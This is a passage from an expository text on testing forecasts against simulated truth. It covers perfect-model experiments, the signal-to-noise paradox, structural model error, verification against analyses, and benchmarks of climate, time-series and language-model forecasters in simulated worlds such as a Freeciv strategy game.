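Potential predictability is therefore a ceiling only if *c*²*S*ᵣ is no greater than *S*ₘ. A model can produce too much random weather or respond too weakly to the ocean, and either fault reduces *S*ₘ and so lowers the supposed ceiling. The usual argument considers only errors that reduce *c*. If *S*ₘ is 0.04, *S*ᵣ is 0.25 and *c* is 0.8, the ensemble average has a correlation of 0.2 with the model's own runs and 0.4 with reality. A perfect-model experiment uses no real outcomes, so it would give 0.2 whatever the value of *S*ᵣ.

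A simulation can also set the limit on forecast skill too high, as Lorenz's early models did because small errors grew too slowly in them. But within the simulation, no forecaster with the same information can expect a better score under a proper scoring rule than one who states the true probabilities.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

In the signal-to-noise paradox, mentioned in the previous section, the ensemble average correlates better with observations than with the ensemble's own members. The best-known examples are winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a large-scale pressure pattern that affects weather across Europe and the North Atlantic. Eade and colleagues (2014) measured the effect with the ratio of predictable components:

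ratio = (correlation of the ensemble average with observations) / √(signal's share of the members' variance)

In the example above, the ratio is 0.4/√0.04 = 0.4/0.2 = 2. A perfect ensemble would have a ratio of 1.

Researchers must estimate the signal's share from a limited number of members. The obvious estimate is the variance of the ensemble average divided by the variance of the members, but this is too high because averaging does not remove all the noise. The table shows how this affects the example.

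| Members averaged | Correlation with reality | Correlation with another run | Ratio using the variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

With ten members, the variance formula gives a ratio below 1, which hides the problem. Dividing one correlation by the other gives 2 in every row, so later studies often use that version. In the table, going from ten members to 100 also raises the correlation with reality from 0.22 to 0.36, which is why forecasters with a weak model signal want very large ensembles.

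A ratio this far from 1 barely affects the spread-error relation. If the members and reality both have a variance of 1, a very large ensemble in the example has a variance of 0.96 around its average, and the average has a mean-square error of 1 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88. The spread and error are the square roots of these values, so the spread exceeds the error by only about 4 percent. Confirming a difference that small would take roughly 1,000 independent forecasts.

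*Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Large-Ensemble Subseasonal Forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2025) lists the main explanations for the paradox. Several are physical errors that would make the models' signal too weak. Models may transmit too little of the influence of tropical weather to higher latitudes, underestimate how long certain weather patterns persist, represent the exchange between air and sea badly, or give too little feedback from passing storms to the large-scale winds. A Bayesian analysis by Siegert and colleagues (2016) of winter forecasts from GloSea5, a Met Office system, gave a probability of over 99 percent that a weak signal made the forecasts not exchangeable with observations.

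The statistical explanation is that the records are too short. With 20 winters, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.05 and 0.72. If the denominator is 0.2, the ratio could range from slightly below zero to 3.6. Adding ensemble members would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 real winters. Finding the paradox in several forecasting systems does not provide independent confirmation either if they all predict the same winters.

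### A test with 100 members

Roberts and Vitart first measured how often a perfect ensemble would appear to show the paradox. They simulated 100 members and 30 start dates with a true correlation of 0.2. The ratio exceeded 1.5 by chance in 30 to 35 percent of cases. With 300 start dates, that fell to about 5 percent.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced 46-day forecasts with 100 members for 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020. For the daily North Atlantic Oscillation, the correlation between the ensemble average and observations rose from about 0.40 on day 20 to 0.46 on day 30. Real skill should not increase as forecasts reach further ahead. Over the same ten days, the ensemble average's correlation with held-out members fell smoothly from 0.38 to 0.27.

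If the members varied as much as reality, correlations of 0.46 and 0.27 would make the spread about 6 percent larger than the error, by the arithmetic used above. With 80 independent start dates, the standard error of the measured forecast error is about 8 percent, so the ensemble could easily appear to satisfy the spread-error relation. On most days after day 22, the measured correlation, spread, error and variances were inconsistent with one another. Taken as exact, they would have implied a negative or complex variance, so at least one of them must have been well off because of the small sample.

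Roberts and Vitart concluded, however, that the paradox in these years was not solely a sampling artefact. The ratio for the daily NAO was above 1 on every day after day 15, which happened in only about 2 percent of comparisons that used held-out members as the truth. When each forecast was averaged over days 16 to 45, which removes much of the daily noise, the winter ratio for the main NAO indices was still about 1.5, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 1.9.

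But the effect disappeared in a much longer set of forecasts, with 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, where the ratio was about 1 at all lead times. Those forecasts had only ten members and a coarser grid, but they were about as skilful as the 100-member forecasts on the 80 dates that both sets covered. If the model's signal were always too weak, the longer record should have made this clearer. The high ratio after 2001 may therefore have been partly luck, or the relationship between the model and the atmosphere may have changed over the decades. The finding concerns forecasts of up to 46 days and doesn't settle the question for seasonal or decadal forecasts, which have far fewer independent start dates.

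When Roberts and Vitart rescaled the ensemble's signal and noise to force the ratio to 1, the corrected spread jumped up and down with lead time, following random variations in the observations. The forecasts gained little skill. Roberts and Vitart recommend testing any such correction on forecasts that weren't used to derive it.

### Structural error

Rescaling an ensemble can correct a signal that is too weak, but structural error is harder to correct. In two papers titled *Indistinguishable States* (2001 and 2004), Judd and Smith compared a perfect model scenario with an imperfect one. With a perfect model and noisy measurements, many starting states fit the data, and the true state is one of them. The forecaster can weight these states by how well they fit, run the model from each, and get probabilities with a clear meaning. An imperfect model generally has no starting state from which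 it stays consistent with the measurements indefinitely. The forecaster can still run an ensemble, but no longer has the same reason to treat the share of members that predict rain as the probability of rain.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argued that even a small structural error can ruin probability forecasts. The demon in the title knows the exact laws and the exact state of the world. One apprentice knows the laws but has imprecise measurements, and the other has imprecise measurements and slightly wrong laws. In the paper's example, they forecast the number of fish in a pond, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second apprentice believes that each value *x* leads to

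4*x*(1 − *x*)

but the true rule is

0.9 × 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.1 × (16/5)*x*(1 − 2*x*² + *x*³)

For the same *x*, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005. The table follows both from a starting value of 0.15.

| Step | Apprentice's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1500 | 0.1500 |
| 1 | 0.5100 | 0.5050 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

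An ensemble does not protect the apprentice. Suppose he knows only that the starting value lies between 0.1499 and 0.1501, and runs his rule from many points in that range. After eight steps, every member of his ensemble lies between 0.90 and 0.94, while every possible true value lies between 0.30 and 0.36. He would give zero probability to every value that could occur. Frigg and his co-authors showed that a bookmaker who set odds with such forecasts could go bankrupt.

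In an identical-twin experiment, the same apprentice would look excellent, because his own rule would also generate the truth.

The starting value matters a lot, though. From 0.15, both paths pass close to 0.5, then 1, then 0, and near 0 a small absolute difference becomes a large relative one. From 0.30, the two paths are still only 0.10 apart after eight steps. Such an example proves that small structural errors can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often they are.

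Critics focused on this gap. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) argued in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* that the fish example does not threaten climate projections in general, because how much harm a model error does depends on the question and the time scale. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) questioned in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* whether sensitivity to small changes in a model's equations (the "hawkmoth effect") is as widespread as sensitivity to its starting state (the "butterfly effect"). Frigg and Smith (2022) replied in *An Ineffective Antidote for Hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail, and that structural error limits probability forecasts in principle if a model is structurally unstable.

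Weather forecasting supports a position between the two. Every weather model has structural errors, and in Privé and Errico's experiments the differences between two models dominated the forecast error after about a day. Yet forecasts remain useful for many days, which forecasters know because they can check them daily. A projection for 2080 has no comparable track record, so the fish example is a stronger reason for caution there, even if nobody knows how typical it is.

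### What model-as-truth tests have found

For such projections, researchers use the model-as-truth tests described earlier. The results have often been encouraging, including for Bishop and Abramowitz's adjustment.

*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner and colleagues, 2020) gave more weight to models that reproduced the past climate well and less to models that resembled others. Brunner and colleagues tested the weighting by treating models from the previous generation as the truth, and it improved skill by about 17 percent on average. When they used real observations instead, the weighting lowered projected warming by the end of the century under high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13 percent.

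These tests support the narrower range only if the Earth differs from the models in much the same way as the models differ from each other. Suppose all the models share an error, which the tests therefore miss, and the Earth would otherwise be a typical member of the collection. If this error has the same variance as the scatter between models, an interval that covers 90 percent of the held-out models would cover the real outcome only about 76 percent of the time. If its variance is three times as large, coverage falls to 59 percent. Adding more models with the same error would make the test more precise but would not reduce this gap.

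The near-copies discussed earlier can do more harm when researchers use the test to choose a method. Suppose 17 models each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, except that the model serving as the truth has one close relative, with which its correlation is 0.9. The average of the other 16 models predicts the truth with an expected squared error of 0.95. A method that identifies the relative and copies it has an error of 0.20, which is 79 percent lower. The Earth has no such relative, so the method that did better in the test would nearly double the error there, because copying a single model gives an error of 2, compared with 1.06 for the average of 16.

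Brunner and colleagues took the truth from an older generation of models. This may reduce the problem, but new models still contain code and assumptions from old ones. Only comparisons with the real climate can reveal an error that every model shares.

### When the real truth is partly a model

Even those comparisons rarely use a truth that is free of modelling. Forecasters often verify against an analysis, which combines measurements with a short-range forecast. If the forecast being scored contributes to the analysis, the two share errors, and the forecast looks more accurate than it is.

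A single temperature shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecast and a thermometer reading have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The best analysis is the average of the two. The difference between the forecast and the reading has a variance of 2. The forecast differs from the analysis by half as much, so the mean-square difference is 0.5. The forecast's real mean-square error is 1, so verification against the analysis hides half of it. An analysis that gave the reading a weight of only 20 percent would be less accurate, but it would reduce the measured error to 0.08. A centre could therefore improve its score by giving its instruments too little weight.

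Centres that produce an ensemble of analyses, each made with slightly altered measurements, can use a remedy proposed in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo, 2015). They verify the forecast against one randomly chosen member instead of the best analysis. In the temperature example, the best analysis has an error variance of 0.5. Verifying against a member that departs from it at random with the same variance raises the measured error from 0.5 to 1, which is the correct value. The random member can stand in for the truth because both scatter around the best analysis in the same way.

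The match is exact only if the analysis makes the best possible use of the measurements, its ensemble is large, and the ensemble's spread equals the error of its average. The forecast must also be the one that went into the analysis.

To see what happens when these conditions fail, Bowler and colleagues used a system whose truth they knew, the apprentice's rule with 3.7 in place of 4. They ran 400 members through 200,000 cycles of forecast and analysis, and varied the size of the forecast error assumed in the analysis. That size determines how much weight the measurements receive. Verification against the ordinary analysis always gave the smallest measured error.

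Measuring forecast error against the system's own analysis also led to the wrong setting. The real error was smallest when the assumed error was about 0.036, but the measured error was smallest at 0.026 with the ordinary analysis and about 0.03 with a perturbed one. Anyone who tuned the system this way would therefore have trusted the forecast too much. Perturbed analyses reduced this mistake but did not eliminate it, and they overstated the error in forecasts further ahead. Bowler and colleagues still judged them better than ordinary analyses in most cases.

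The choice of analysis can also decide which of two models looks better. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, compared the European centre's physics-based model HRES with two machine-learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, for the year 2020. Each model issues one value rather than a distribution, so they converted all the forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and calculated the CRPS. They scored the forecasts against two truths. One was the centre's operational analysis, which also supplied the starting states for HRES. The other was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that both machine-learned models were trained on and started from.

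For sea-level pressure and wind speed, the ranking was generally the same whichever analysis served as the truth, with GraphCast first, Pangu-Weather second and HRES third. For temperature two metres above the ground, GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather under both analyses, but the rank of HRES changed, and at very many locations its difference from the other models was not statistically significant.

The difficulty arose partly because the models had started from different analyses. ERA5 uses measurements taken several hours after the forecast's starting time, which aren't yet available to a real-time analysis. When Gneiting and colleagues started all three models from the operational analysis and used that analysis as the truth, GraphCast came first for every variable and lead time. HRES beat Pangu-Weather for temperature, while Pangu-Weather generally did better for pressure and wind.

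The two analyses gave similar estimates of overall skill when each model was scored against the analysis it started from. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecasts scored 0.843 with the operational analysis and 0.865 with ERA5. In the other 29 comparisons for the two machine-learned models, the scores differed by at most 0.018. Differences this small hardly matter to someone deciding whether a forecast is useful, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

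## Machine-learned forecasters tested in simulated worlds

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5, so a fair test must use years kept out of their training data. They can also be tested on each new day's weather, but other machine-learned forecasters are harder to check. Nobody can yet verify a climate projection for 2050, and a language model may have read about the event it is supposed to predict. Models that forecast numerical series, such as monthly sales, have a similar problem. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count in which only about 6 percent of the 401 datasets used to test 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. A simulated truth avoids this overlap because the experimenter can generate it after training ends.

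### Predicting a climate model's future

*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common set of tests to assess how well climate models predict regional changes in temperature and precipitation by 2050, whether the models use physics, machine learning or both. Some of the tests use observations since 2015, but that period is so short that each score for a model's trajectory uses only 8 to 11 annual values. The perfect-model tests use simulated futures, which cover a much longer period.

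The generator is an Earth system model, a climate model that may also include vegetation, ice sheets and the carbon cycle. The forecaster is a model that learns from data instead of starting from physical equations. It trains on the Earth system model's simulation of the past, which ends in 2014. It must then predict the temperature and precipitation that the Earth system model simulates for the future under a medium scenario for greenhouse gas emissions. The main score is the fair CRPS. Submitters must supply at least three ensemble members, preferably ten.

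In the first version of the benchmark, forecasters could also train on future simulations, so they mostly had to interpolate between scenarios. Now they have to predict a climate warmer than any in their training data.

Success with one Earth system model could be luck, so Watson-Parris and colleagues provide three, with very different climate sensitivities. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, is about 5.2°C in CESM2, 3.6°C in MPI-ESM and 2.3°C in GISS ModelE2. A forecaster that learned nothing from the training data and always predicted the warming of a planet with a sensitivity of 3.6°C would look excellent on MPI-ESM. If warming by 2050 were proportional to sensitivity, its forecast would be about 30 percent too low for CESM2 and 57 percent too high for GISS ModelE2. The real differences by 2050 would be smaller, because the oceans take centuries to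 warm fully, but no fixed guess could match all three models.

However, only the CESM2 test is compulsory. A forecaster that predicted strong warming everywhere could do well on it, and the other two tests guard against such luck only if submitters choose to take them.

To pass all three, a forecaster would have to infer from each simulated past how strongly that model responds to greenhouse gases. This is difficult because aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, cool the climate by an uncertain amount. A sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling can warm as much over the historical period as a less sensitive one with weak cooling.

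Watson-Parris and colleagues measured this ambiguity in a separate experiment with simulated truth. They used the global temperature record from another Earth system model, NorESM2-LM, as the observations, and estimated sensitivity and aerosol cooling with a much simpler climate model. With data up to 2014, the estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost one degree. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 reduced the variance by 42 to 54 percent (and the standard deviation by 24 to 32 percent), depending on which of three NorESM2-LM runs served as the truth. The researchers call these figures illustrative, partly because the calculation treats related statistics as independent, which probably makes the added years look more informative than they are.

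The perfect-model forecasters also train only on data up to 2014. They receive regional detail that the simple experiment ignored, but even a very good one may have to give a wide range for 2050. A forecaster that gives a narrow range and happens to be right could then outscore it on a single simulated future.

To prevent leakage, the rules bar developers from using observations from 2015 onwards, the future simulations from the three test models, and the records of ancient climates that the benchmark uses in other tests. Submitters must list their training data and declare that they followed the rules. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to release the perfect-model test data publicly, so the benchmark relies on honest declarations.

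Developers may also train on future simulations from other Earth system models if those simulations began before the test period. Some of these models may share code with the test models, which allows a weaker form of the near-copy problem in model-as-truth tests.

The CRPS penalises too little spread only mildly, but the benchmark also separately checks spread against the CESM Large Ensemble, a set of runs of one climate model that differ only in their starting states. Submitters produce a large ensemble, and the benchmark compares how much the members of each ensemble vary and where on the map they vary most. A forecaster that has learned only the average response to greenhouse gases would produce nearly identical members. If temperatures in some region had a standard deviation of 0.5°C among the CESM runs and 0.1°C among the forecaster's members, the ratio of variances would be 0.04 instead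 of 1. A ratio of 1 shows that the amount of spread is right, but the ensemble could still warm too much or too little.

Watson-Parris and colleagues caution that the perfect-model tests measure how well a method generalises across the physics of different models, not how well it predicts the real climate. The paper sets out a detailed protocol for these tests but does not yet report any scores from them. Its two scorecards rate 24 existing climate models against real observations.

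### Forecasting a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores about 30 language models on their forecasts of simulated futures. The futures come from Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight each other. Computer players with fixed rules control the civilisations. For each of 11 games, or worlds, the language model receives a report on the first 60 turns, with tables of cities, treasuries, technologies and other quantities. It then forecasts the state of the game at every 30th turn from turn 90 to turn 270.

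In one world, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities on turn 60. A binary question is whether it will have more than 25 on turn 240, and the matching continuous question is how many it will have. For continuous questions, the language model gives five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Lee and colleagues score the benchmark's 4,655 binary questions with the Brier score and its 2,310 continuous questions with the CRPS. They divide each CRPS by a fixed range for the quantity, such as 40 cities or 2,000 gold, so they can average the results.

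They also asked questions whose answers were already in the report, to check that the language models could read it. Nine models for which they give detailed results had Brier scores below 0.032 on these questions, so misreading the report can't explain much of these models' forecast error.

The same nine models, all from 2025, did much worse at forecasting the future. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a forecaster who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. The chance part of the expected Brier score, *q*(1 − *q*), is at most 0.25. If luck in the outcomes played no role, at least 0.063 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would therefore be forecast error, and its probabilities would have a root-mean-square error of at least 25 percentage points.

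Errors generally grew with the horizon. The average Brier score of the nine models rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.287 at turn 210, then fell slightly to 0.264 at turn 270. A constant forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25, would have done better at turns 210 and 270. The scaled CRPS rose at every step, from 0.134 to 0.639. The last value suggests that some outcomes or forecasts were far outside the assumed ranges, because always forecasting the midpoint would score no worse than 0.5 if every outcome stayed within its range.

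Lee and colleagues also cite an anonymous companion analysis of the treasury questions, which found that by turns 240 to 270 about half of the treasuries were below the language model's stated 10th percentile. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only a tenth would have been. The report on Komi's world shows how this could happen. Komi's treasury rises at every reading, from 50 gold on turn 1 to 261 on turn 60, and nothing in those readings indicates how low it might fall after a war.

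Such a large error is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the companion analysis used the same 11 worlds, and all the treasuries in a world rose or fell together, so that each world counted as only one observation. With calibrated forecasts, five or more of the 11 would still fall below the 10th percentile only about 0.3 percent of the time.

### Changing the game and forecasting again

A simulated world also lets researchers test forecasts of what would happen if somebody intervened. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the game continue. They told the language models about the change, asked for new forecasts, and compared both the new and original forecasts with what happened in the changed game.

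The new forecasts were better on average for all nine models. Brier scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

These gains do not necessarily mean that the language models understood the effects of the change. An overconfident forecaster can also improve by becoming more cautious. If an event has a 60 percent chance, lowering a forecast from 90 to 80 percent improves the expected Brier score by 0.05, even if the forecaster lowered it for the wrong reason.

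As a placebo, Lee and colleagues gave another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a conditional question with no real change. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as its original 0.169, but rose to 0.360 with the real change of government. They concluded that the model was responding to the change itself and not merely to the word "if". That seems reasonable, but 0.360 is far worse than the score from always forecasting 50 percent. To find out whether the model misjudged the effect of a republic or the changed games were simply harder to predict, one would also have to score its original forecasts against the changed games.

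Continuing each game only once also fails to isolate the effect of the intervention. As in the early weather experiments, a small change can have large accidental effects, so a gift of gold could alter a battle many turns later. Continuing both versions of the game many times with different random numbers could separate the average effect from such accidents. Lee and colleagues suggest repeated continuations as a future extension.

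### How much the 4,655 questions show

All the questions about one world depend on the same future. If Komi conquers its neighbours, the answers to many questions about cities, territory and treasuries will change together. The 4,655 binary questions therefore contain less information than 4,655 independent ones would.

A standard formula estimates how much less. For *N* questions with *m* in each world and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of any two questions from the same world, the effective number is

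*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The benchmark has about 423 binary questions per world. If the correlation *ρ* is 0.05, the effective number of questions is 4,655/22.1, or about 210. The value of *ρ* is an assumption, so the table shows results for several values. It also shows results for the same number of questions drawn from 100 worlds.

| Assumed correlation within a world | Effective questions, 11 worlds | Effective questions, 100 worlds |
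|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,655 | 4,655 |
| 0.01 | 890 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 210 | 1,420 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 840 |

With a correlation of 0.05, more questions about the same 11 worlds could never raise the effective number of questions above 220, and adding worlds would help much more.

The number of independent questions matters for judging GPT-5.1, the best of the nine models, which had a Brier score of 0.220. A forecaster who always says either 80 or 20 percent, and leans the right way 70 percent of the time, would have the same score. With 4,655 independent questions, this forecaster's advantage over always saying 50 percent would be more than seven standard errors. With 210, it would be only about 1.6, which is not strong evidence of any skill. By the standard that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used for their leaderboard, 210 questions are enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.026 between two forecasters'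 scores. The benchmark can therefore probably separate the best model from the worst, which are 0.093 apart, but not models with similar scores.

Lee and colleagues tested whether skill in the game relates to skill in the real world by comparing 30 language models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench, which uses real events. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Treating the models as independent gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models are versions of one another. The correlation was highest for forecasts of turn 90, at 0.63, and lowest for turn 210, at 0.17.

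More capable language models tend to do better at most tasks, so results from the game and ForecastBench would agree somewhat even if the game measured nothing specific to forecasting. Lee and colleagues also report correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. These are 0.48 for the game and 0.68 for ForecastBench, with signs adjusted so that positive values mean more capable models do better. Controlling for general capability reduces the 0.43 correlation between the game and ForecastBench to about 0.16. This estimate is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, but a value that small is compatible with zero in a sample of 30.

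The human comparison is even less informative. Ten people answered 24 continuous questions about two worlds, and their combined forecast scored 0.154, while spreading probability evenly over the available answers would have scored 0.152. Lee and colleagues treat this as a test of whether people can do the task at all, and don't present the benchmark as a substitute for forecasting real events. The computer players follow fixed rules, whereas people and governments adapt to each other.

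### Series with known formulas

A formula with random noise gives the experimenter more control than a game does. Ebrahim and colleagues used nine such formulas to test TimesFM-3, a neural network with 330 million parameters that Google Research released in August 2026. It is a time-series foundation model, meaning that it learned from a very large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training.

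They compared it with classical methods that fit a separate statistical model to each series. These included AutoARIMA, which predicts from past values and past errors, AutoETS, which gives more weight to recent values, and Theta. The comparison also included a combination of these three methods and the "seasonal naive" rule, which repeats the value from one season earlier, or the latest value if the series has no seasons.

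Some of the nine formulas produce series that fluctuate around a steady level or follow a seasonal pattern. Others produce a sudden jump, growth that levels off, or demand that is zero most of the time. Ebrahim and colleagues combined each formula with four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values) and generated 200 series for each of the 36 resulting scenarios. Each method forecast the next 12 values. The main score was the average absolute error divided by the error of the naive rule on the past data. They also counted how often outcomes fell inside each method's 80 percent intervals.

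When the formula is known, the best interval can be calculated exactly. In the simplest process, each value's distance from 100 is 0.7 times the previous value's distance, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A perfect 80 percent interval extends 2.56 on either side of the forecast for the next value and 3.59 for the value 12 steps ahead. Ebrahim and colleagues instead counted outcomes, which works the same way for real series.

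| Method | Scenarios with the lowest error | Largest error relative to the best method | Average gap between coverage and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.31 times | 4.7 points |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 2.22 times | 6.6 points |
| Combination | 2 | 3.00 times | 8.9 points |
| AutoETS | 2 | 3.50 times | 10.1 points |
| Theta | 2 | 4.69 times | 12.7 points |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 5.65 times | 14.4 points |

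TimesFM-3 was rarely far behind the best method, but it did not clearly beat AutoARIMA. It had 11 statistically significant wins against AutoARIMA and nine losses. On one type of seasonal series with at least four full cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21 to 24 percent lower than TimesFM-3's.

Before making any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues predicted that the classical methods would win when the data came from a formula of the kind they fit, especially on short series. They found the opposite on the shortest series. With two yearly cycles of monthly data generated by an ETS formula, AutoETS had an error of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive rule. AutoETS always selected a model without seasons because two cycles were too few to estimate a seasonal one. A forecaster who has to estimate parameters can therefore fail even when the right formula is available,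 whereas the forecaster in Lorenz's identical-twin experiment also received the right parameter values.

An additional test shows how much such failures contribute to the figures in the table. When Ebrahim and colleagues specified the correct form of an ARIMA model and estimated only its parameters, the model beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. They did not interpret the result for one of the 16 because most of the fits failed to converge.

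The ratio to the best method also depends on which methods are compared. In a later version of the experiment, with new parameters for every series, the classical methods were no longer given the season length and had to detect it. AutoARIMA's largest ratio was then 1.58, almost equal to TimesFM-3's 1.55. AutoARIMA's ratio fell because the seasonal naive rule did much worse without the correct season length. AutoARIMA itself had not improved in its worst scenario. Ebrahim and colleagues chose this worst-case measure after seeing the results, so its ranking deserves less weight than their planned comparisons.

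Scores based on absolute error can also make a method look better than it is. In the series where about 70 percent of values are zero, TimesFM-3 had an error 22 to 27 percent lower than the best classical method, but always forecasting zero had an even lower error. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median here is zero or close to it, so a shop that followed either forecast would keep running out of stock. When Ebrahim and colleagues scored whole distributions instead, a forecast based on the past frequencies of each value did slightly better than TimesFM-3.

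### Coverage on simulated and real series

Averaged over the nine formulas, TimesFM-3's 80 percent intervals contained between 80 and 83 percent of outcomes at every series length. Large errors in both directions offset each other in these averages, with coverage in individual scenarios ranging from 58 to 92 percent. With 200 series in each scenario, chance would usually move coverage by less than six points, even if all 12 outcomes in a series fell inside or outside their intervals together.

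Coverage also has to be judged together with interval width. After a sudden jump in the past data, the classical methods' intervals contained 97 to nearly 100 percent of outcomes, because these methods treated the jump as ordinary variation and produced very wide intervals. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89 percent of outcomes.

Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps and found problems that a 12-step test would have missed. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 79 percent over the first 12 steps to 76 percent over the last 24, and AutoARIMA's fell from 76 to 72 percent. On series that had grown and then levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast dropped to 128 by the last step. Two other foundation models also predicted a decline, although the true series stayed level.

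Because these series were simulated, TimesFM-3 could not have seen them before, but its training data included other synthetic series, some with similar patterns. Ebrahim and colleagues could not measure how much this helped its forecasts.

They also checked whether results from the simulation carried over to 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. With randomly chosen parameters, the simulated series resembled about three quarters of the real ones in trend, seasonality and other general features. For each real series, they used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with AutoARIMA. The rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results was 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.13. The simulated series were therefore almost useless for choosing between the two methods, even though they resembled most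 of the real series.

The simulation's averages did not carry over well to the real series either. TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA performed about equally on these, although most were seasonal and of lengths at which AutoARIMA had done better in the simulation. TimesFM-3's 80 percent intervals contained 76.5 percent of the real outcomes. TimesFM-3 may have been trained on the M4 data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also compared the two methods on 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ended. AutoARIMA had the lower average error, 0.540 against 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant.

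### Learning probabilities from single outcomes

Simulated truth can be used to train forecasters as well as test them. When a language model is trained on real events, the feedback shows only whether each event happened, not how probable it was. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), tested whether such noisy feedback is enough for training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75.

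Levy trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways. In the first, the training program rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. In the second, it treated the correct number as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so a correct answer of 40 became 100 with a 40 percent chance and 0 otherwise. In the third, it rewarded only the correct format, so the model received no information about the answers.

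Even with random targets, the correct answer got the best reward on average, because the reward was based on squared error, a proper scoring rule. But the advantage was small. With a true answer of 40, a guess of 50 gets a better reward than a guess of 40 whenever the random target is 100, which happens 40 percent of the time.

After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers solved about 75 percent, and the one rewarded only for format solved about 67.5 percent. The model trained on random outcomes solved about 65 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful. Training on random outcomes brought no visible benefit, but its average was one standard deviation below the format-only result, which is weak evidence that it made the model worse.

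The training method may itself have caused the failure. For each problem, the model produced 16 answers, and training made the better ones more likely. The method, called GRPO, also divided the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose all the answers are close to 40, which is the true probability. If the target is 100, training pushes the answers up, and if it is 0, training pushes them down. With squared error and no division, the strength of each push is proportional to the distance from the target, so the average push is

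0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0

and the answers stay at 40. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong. The average then becomes

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

which moves the answers towards 0 even though they were already right. True answers above 50 would drift towards 100 in the same way. The division therefore undoes the effect of the proper score and teaches the model to be overconfident.

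Levy later added a note acknowledging that other researchers had found better calibration without this division, and that using it weakened the thesis's results on learning from outcomes. The experiment therefore does not show whether a language model could learn probabilities from single outcomes with a training method that keeps the score proper.

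## Simulated data for detecting changes in AI progress

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, governments and developers would want to know within months. A few researchers have used simulated histories to test methods for detecting such changes. In the most detailed test, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built a change of pace into simulated AI progress and measured how long its method took to detect the change.

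### One number for each model

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can measure progress only for a short time. Weak models all score close to 0 percent, and a few years later strong models all score close to 100 percent. Ho and colleagues joined many benchmarks into one long scale by assuming that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95 percent on one with a slope of 3.

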